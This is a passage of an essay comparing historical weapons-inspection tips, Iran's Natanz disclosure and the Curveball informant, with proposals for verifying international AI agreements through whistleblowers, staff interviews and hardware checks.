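Sorting the tips first recovers part of the loss. Suppose an experienced official can read a tip in ten minutes and reject 80% of the false ones while losing only 10% of the true ones. Reading all 205 would take about 34 hours and leave roughly 52, about a quarter of them true. The team could then send 33 letters and expect to find eight or nine skipped tests. But the official would have to judge the tips by their content. If she rejected every tip whose sender didn't answer a question, and anonymous sources returned as rarely as they do to corporate hotlines, she would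 keep fewer than five of the 15 true tips.

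## Weapons inspections: Natanz, Curveball and proposals for AI treaties

A company usually has to answer a regulator's letter, but a government that may have broken a treaty can refuse, delay or lie, and nobody can easily force it to open a building. Weapons inspectors have worked under these conditions for decades. Two disclosures from the early 2000s had very different results. In one, an exile group named a secret nuclear site in Iran, and inspectors found two uranium plants there. In the other, an informant described Iraqi biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the United States cited them in its case for war.

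Neither tip was strictly anonymous. The exile group spoke at a press conference, although it is still unclear who had told it about the site. The informant, code-named Curveball, was a confidential source for German intelligence, which knew his identity. But the American analysts who relied on him could not question him, so they were in much the same position as an official who receives an unsigned message.

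### What inspectors found at Natanz

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, needed Iran's permission to inspect the sites (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*).

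In September the IAEA's director general asked Iran's vice president whether the reports were true. They agreed on a visit, which was first planned for October but took place on 21 February 2003. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), Iran then declared for the first time two plants at Natanz for enriching uranium with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the form needed for reactor fuel or, at higher concentrations, for bombs. The smaller plant already had more than 100 of its 1,000 planned centrifuge casings, and the larger one was to hold over 50,000 centrifuges. Iran also confirmed that it was building a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which some reactors use.

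The NCRI was therefore right about both places, but the IAEA did not list the construction as a violation. Under the rules then in force, Iran did not have to describe a new nuclear facility until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it, and it did not have to declare a heavy water plant at all. The violations that the IAEA reported in June 2003 mainly concerned 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds that Iran had imported in 1991 without declaring them, and the places where it had stored and processed them. The supplier country had recently confirmed the import after repeated questions, so the press conference was not the only thing that led to this finding.

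Inspectors learned more from a workshop in Tehran that belonged to the Kalaye Electric Company. Public reports suggested that Iran might have enriched uranium there. Iran replied that staff had made centrifuge parts there but had never used nuclear material. It first refused to let inspectors in, then opened part of the workshop in March and the rest in May. The Arms Control Association reports that inspectors took samples in August. The IAEA said these contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium.

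In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop between 1999 and 2002. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran dismantled the test equipment at the end of 2002, after the press conference but before the first visit. It failed to remove every trace of the uranium.

The NCRI's most serious accusation, that Iran was developing nuclear weapons, was much harder to prove. PBS (2003) reported that Iran had acknowledged an 18-year centrifuge programme but that the IAEA had "no evidence" of an attempt to build a bomb. The IAEA's board did not formally find Iran in breach of its obligations until 24 September 2005, three years after the press conference. Gerami and Goldschmidt link the delay to political divisions over the US-led war in Iraq.

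### Who told the exile group?

The NCRI probably did not discover Natanz. The US government had reportedly briefed the IAEA on Iran's secret activities almost three months before the NCRI's press conference. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) quotes a trade journalist's report that the Americans supplied the sites' exact coordinates and that IAEA staff then examined the sites on commercial satellite photographs. Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control researcher who wrote the post, believes somebody leaked the information to the NCRI. The group wrongly described Natanz as a site for making nuclear fuel.

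ProPublica, which interviewed ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials, gives a different account. It reports that Israel's spy agency, the Mossad, discovered the plant in 2000 and tipped off an Iranian dissident group, which revealed it publicly two years later. Intelligence officials in both countries had reason to claim the credit, and neither account is proven.

The origin of the NCRI's information affects how much its press conference added to what the IAEA already knew. If Lewis is right, an analyst who treated the American briefing and the NCRI's announcement as independent tips would have counted the same intelligence twice. If the information came from the Mossad, the two tips might have been independent, but the IAEA probably couldn't tell.

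The group's record was not much help either. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), a resistance group linked to the NCRI had revealed two "secret" nuclear sites in 1992 that turned out to be the sites of abandoned French and Russian power reactor projects. Anyone who dismissed the NCRI because of that mistake would have missed Natanz. Even in 2002, only some of the group's information proved accurate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), and being right about Natanz did not make its later claims reliable. It said that Iran was secretly enriching uranium in a Tehran suburb, but *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (Baxter, 2015) reports that a visitor to the site found a facility for making identity documents, as Iran had said.

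The press conference still helped the IAEA, because the director general could ask Iran about sites that had been in the news without revealing what American intelligence had told him. But Iran also learned from the publicity that inspectors might come, which may be why it dismantled the equipment in Tehran.

### The informant Washington could not question

A US commission later investigated how Curveball, a defector, misled American intelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, German intelligence controlled access to him and passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. He said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident at one production site killed 12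 people.

The Germans told the Americans that Curveball did not know English and would refuse to speak to them. But one American official met him in May 2000 and noticed that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. The National Security Archive adds that German intelligence refused to vouch for his information or to give transcripts of his interviews to the CIA.

The DIA did not try to check Curveball's background. It thought its job was to pass on the reports, and it left analysts to judge them. CIA analysts found his descriptions detailed and technically plausible. That was evidence that he understood the equipment, but he could have understood it without having seen such a laboratory.

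Satellite images contradicted part of Curveball's story by showing a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories took. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In a memorandum, the CIA treated years of fruitless searches as a sign that the laboratories were "well hidden". Anyone who reasons this way cannot discover that a source is wrong, because they will count both finding the laboratories and failing to find them as support for his story.

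Before Curveball, American agencies had written that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002 their joint estimate stated with "high confidence" that it did. The estimate attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to several sources, but Curveball had provided about 100 reports and three other people had provided one each. The DIA had already declared one of the three a fabricator but never withdrew his report, and analysts started using it again two months later. Another took back his story in 2003.

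Some CIA officers objected. The head of the division that dealt with German intelligence later said a German official had told him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. He also said he had warned the CIA's director and deputy director before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The director denied they had discussed it, and his deputy did not remember any warning. Powell presented Curveball's claims without knowing about these doubts.

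After the invasion, investigators found that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme had begun there. Travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and in May it withdrew all his reports. The CIA suspected he had lied to obtain permanent asylum. It might have found him out four years earlier if it had been able to ask about his job and his travels.

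### What inspectors could check

Both sources had reasons to mislead. The NCRI wanted to discredit Iran's government, and Curveball apparently wanted asylum. But a source's motive is a poor guide to whether a claim is true, because a government's opponents also have strong reasons to look for its secrets.

Neither the IAEA nor the CIA could freely question the person who had first described the facilities. This mattered much less at Natanz, because satellites could photograph the construction site and inspectors could eventually go inside. Curveball described mobile laboratories in a country that UN inspectors had left in 1998, so analysts had little to examine except his story.

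The skipped-test tip is closer to the Natanz claim, because it points to a log that should exist at a known company. A tip that a government has hidden a team somewhere to train a dangerous model is more like Curveball's. Even if inspectors found the right building, delay could hurt the inspection more than it did in Tehran, because a developer can copy a model elsewhere and delete the original in much less time than it takes to clean uranium out of a workshop. The best remaining evidence might be other companies' records, such as electricity bills or chip deliveries.

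Inspectors can also lose access. The Congressional Research Service reports that the IAEA has stopped almost all its inspections in Iran since the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February 2026. If somebody reported another secret site like Natanz today, the agency might have only satellite images to check the claim.

### How inspectors might talk to AI staff

Several researchers have proposed agreements in which states would limit dangerous AI development and check each other's compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check. Three use hardware, such as security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. The others rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

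Baker and colleagues doubt that ordinary secure internet tools would protect sources in a state that closely watches its AI staff. Tor, the network that SecureDrop uses, cannot protect a source if a camera films her screen or the state has secretly taken over her computer. The state might also block or alter her message.

Under one proposal, inspectors would meet staff in a building that the inspectors physically control, near the developer's offices. The agreement would require the state to send relevant employees there regularly, whether or not they had anything to report, and every visit would last the same amount of time. Someone watching the entrance would therefore be unable to tell a whistleblower from the other visitors.

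Employees could also expose violations they did not know about by reading their employer's official declarations about their own work. Each would read them on a computer in the building, while representatives of both sides supervised without seeing her screen. The inspectors could take only a short code computed from the files, to check that she had read the same declarations the state had made elsewhere. The engineer in the skipped-test case might read that her company had tested the new model before anyone used it, and tell the inspectors that this was untrue.

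A state might send impostors or leave out the people who knew too much. To catch this, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors look up the visitors' publications and social media, test whether they have the knowledge their jobs require, and check that the number of staff is plausible. An impostor could also reveal the deception. Some suppliers, such as the chipmaker TSMC, have around 100,000 employees, so only the most relevant employees would visit. The rest could still use Tor if the state was not watching them closely.

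All this requires the cooperation of the state under inspection. Baker and colleagues concede that a state might divide up the work so carefully, and choose such loyal staff, that everyone involved would lie. Reassurance from the staff would then be fairly weak evidence. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheating state has a 50% chance of getting every visitor to confirm its declarations. Even if an honest state's staff would always confirm them, confirmation from every visitor lowers the probability of cheating only to 11%.

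### Would whistleblowers find a secret project?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to enforce limits on AI research and puts whistleblowers first among those aimed at covert projects. He writes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering "would likely be the most effective" ways to detect such projects.

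Scher describes the ranking as an informal assessment of costs and benefits, so whistleblowers may rank where they do partly because they are cheap and unintrusive. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Both judgements could be right, since whistleblowers might be among the best ways to find secret projects and still miss most of them.

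These papers argue from precedent and design, not from tests of a whistleblower programme. The SEC's programme, which Scher cites as a model, is an imperfect precedent. An American employee can report through a lawyer and sue an employer who retaliates, but someone who exposed a secret state project might go to prison. The nuclear precedent supports intelligence gathering more than whistleblowing. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, and both accounts of how Natanz was exposed fit that pattern.

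A tip also has to lead to an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever used this right. An AI agreement could include the same right, but a government would have to be willing to use it against a rival, perhaps on the basis of a single anonymous tip.

### When fewer people know

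The case for relying on insiders is strongest when many people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 people credited as contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Suppose 300 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. The table shows how quickly this chance falls if the group is smaller or its members are less likely to report.

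| People who know | Each has a 1% chance of reporting | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |

A state that wanted to cheat would choose a small, loyal team, and AI is making small teams more capable. Scher cites an estimate that researchers used less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide to develop about half of the new methods behind two leading models. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. He also expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, perhaps eventually all of it, at which point a secret project would need chips but hardly any researchers.

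Baker and colleagues reply that people may still be needed to lead projects, oversee the use of AI systems, and build and maintain data centres. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems used as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove this training, but the people it needed to do so could become whistleblowers.

These replies are more convincing for a large data centre than for eight chips in an office. Scher points out that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret project would therefore eventually need more chips to test its ideas properly. That would involve more suppliers and technicians, but the project might already have made considerable progress by then.

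### Planted informants and disguised spies

A government could also plant a false source. It might accuse a rival of cheating to provoke an intrusive inspection, or send so many false reports that inspectors overlooked a true one. The CIA concluded that an exile group, the Iraqi National Congress, had done something similar before the Iraq war by directing a source who reported that Iraq might be building a new nuclear facility. The CIA later judged him a fabricator, though his report had little effect on its overall assessment. The CIA found no evidence that the group had directed Curveball.

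Baker and colleagues recognise that financial rewards could encourage false allegations and suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm a claim independently. This should discourage people who lie for money, but not an agent who already works for a rival government. Inspectors would therefore need independent confirmation before they accused a state, whether or not the source wanted a reward.

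Asylum is harder to offer safely. Baker and colleagues list it as a possible incentive, and Scher would extend it to a whistleblower's family. It may be the only incentive that could persuade someone in a repressive state to speak, but the CIA thought Curveball was lying to get it. A government can withhold money until inspectors confirm a claim, but it can't leave a source in danger for two years while they try. It could instead base asylum on the danger the person faces, so a more dramatic story would not improve their chances.

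The inspected state also has reason to worry, because an engineer who can describe a skipped test can probably also describe how her company trained the model. Scher thinks whistleblowing carries little risk of misuse, but a government that must send its best engineers to meet a rival's inspectors may disagree. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree beforehand on what inspectors may ask and what staff may reveal. Under their proposal, a source could describe a violation in general terms and say where to look, but could not hand over digital copies of models, data or code. If inspectors pressed for trade secrets, staff could tell their employer.

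This last safeguard could expose whistleblowers. If employers may ask every employee who attended a meeting what happened there, anyone who reported a violation will have to lie convincingly. Inspectors could reduce the danger by asking everyone in the same job the same questions. A whistleblower could then describe the questions truthfully without revealing how she had answered them.
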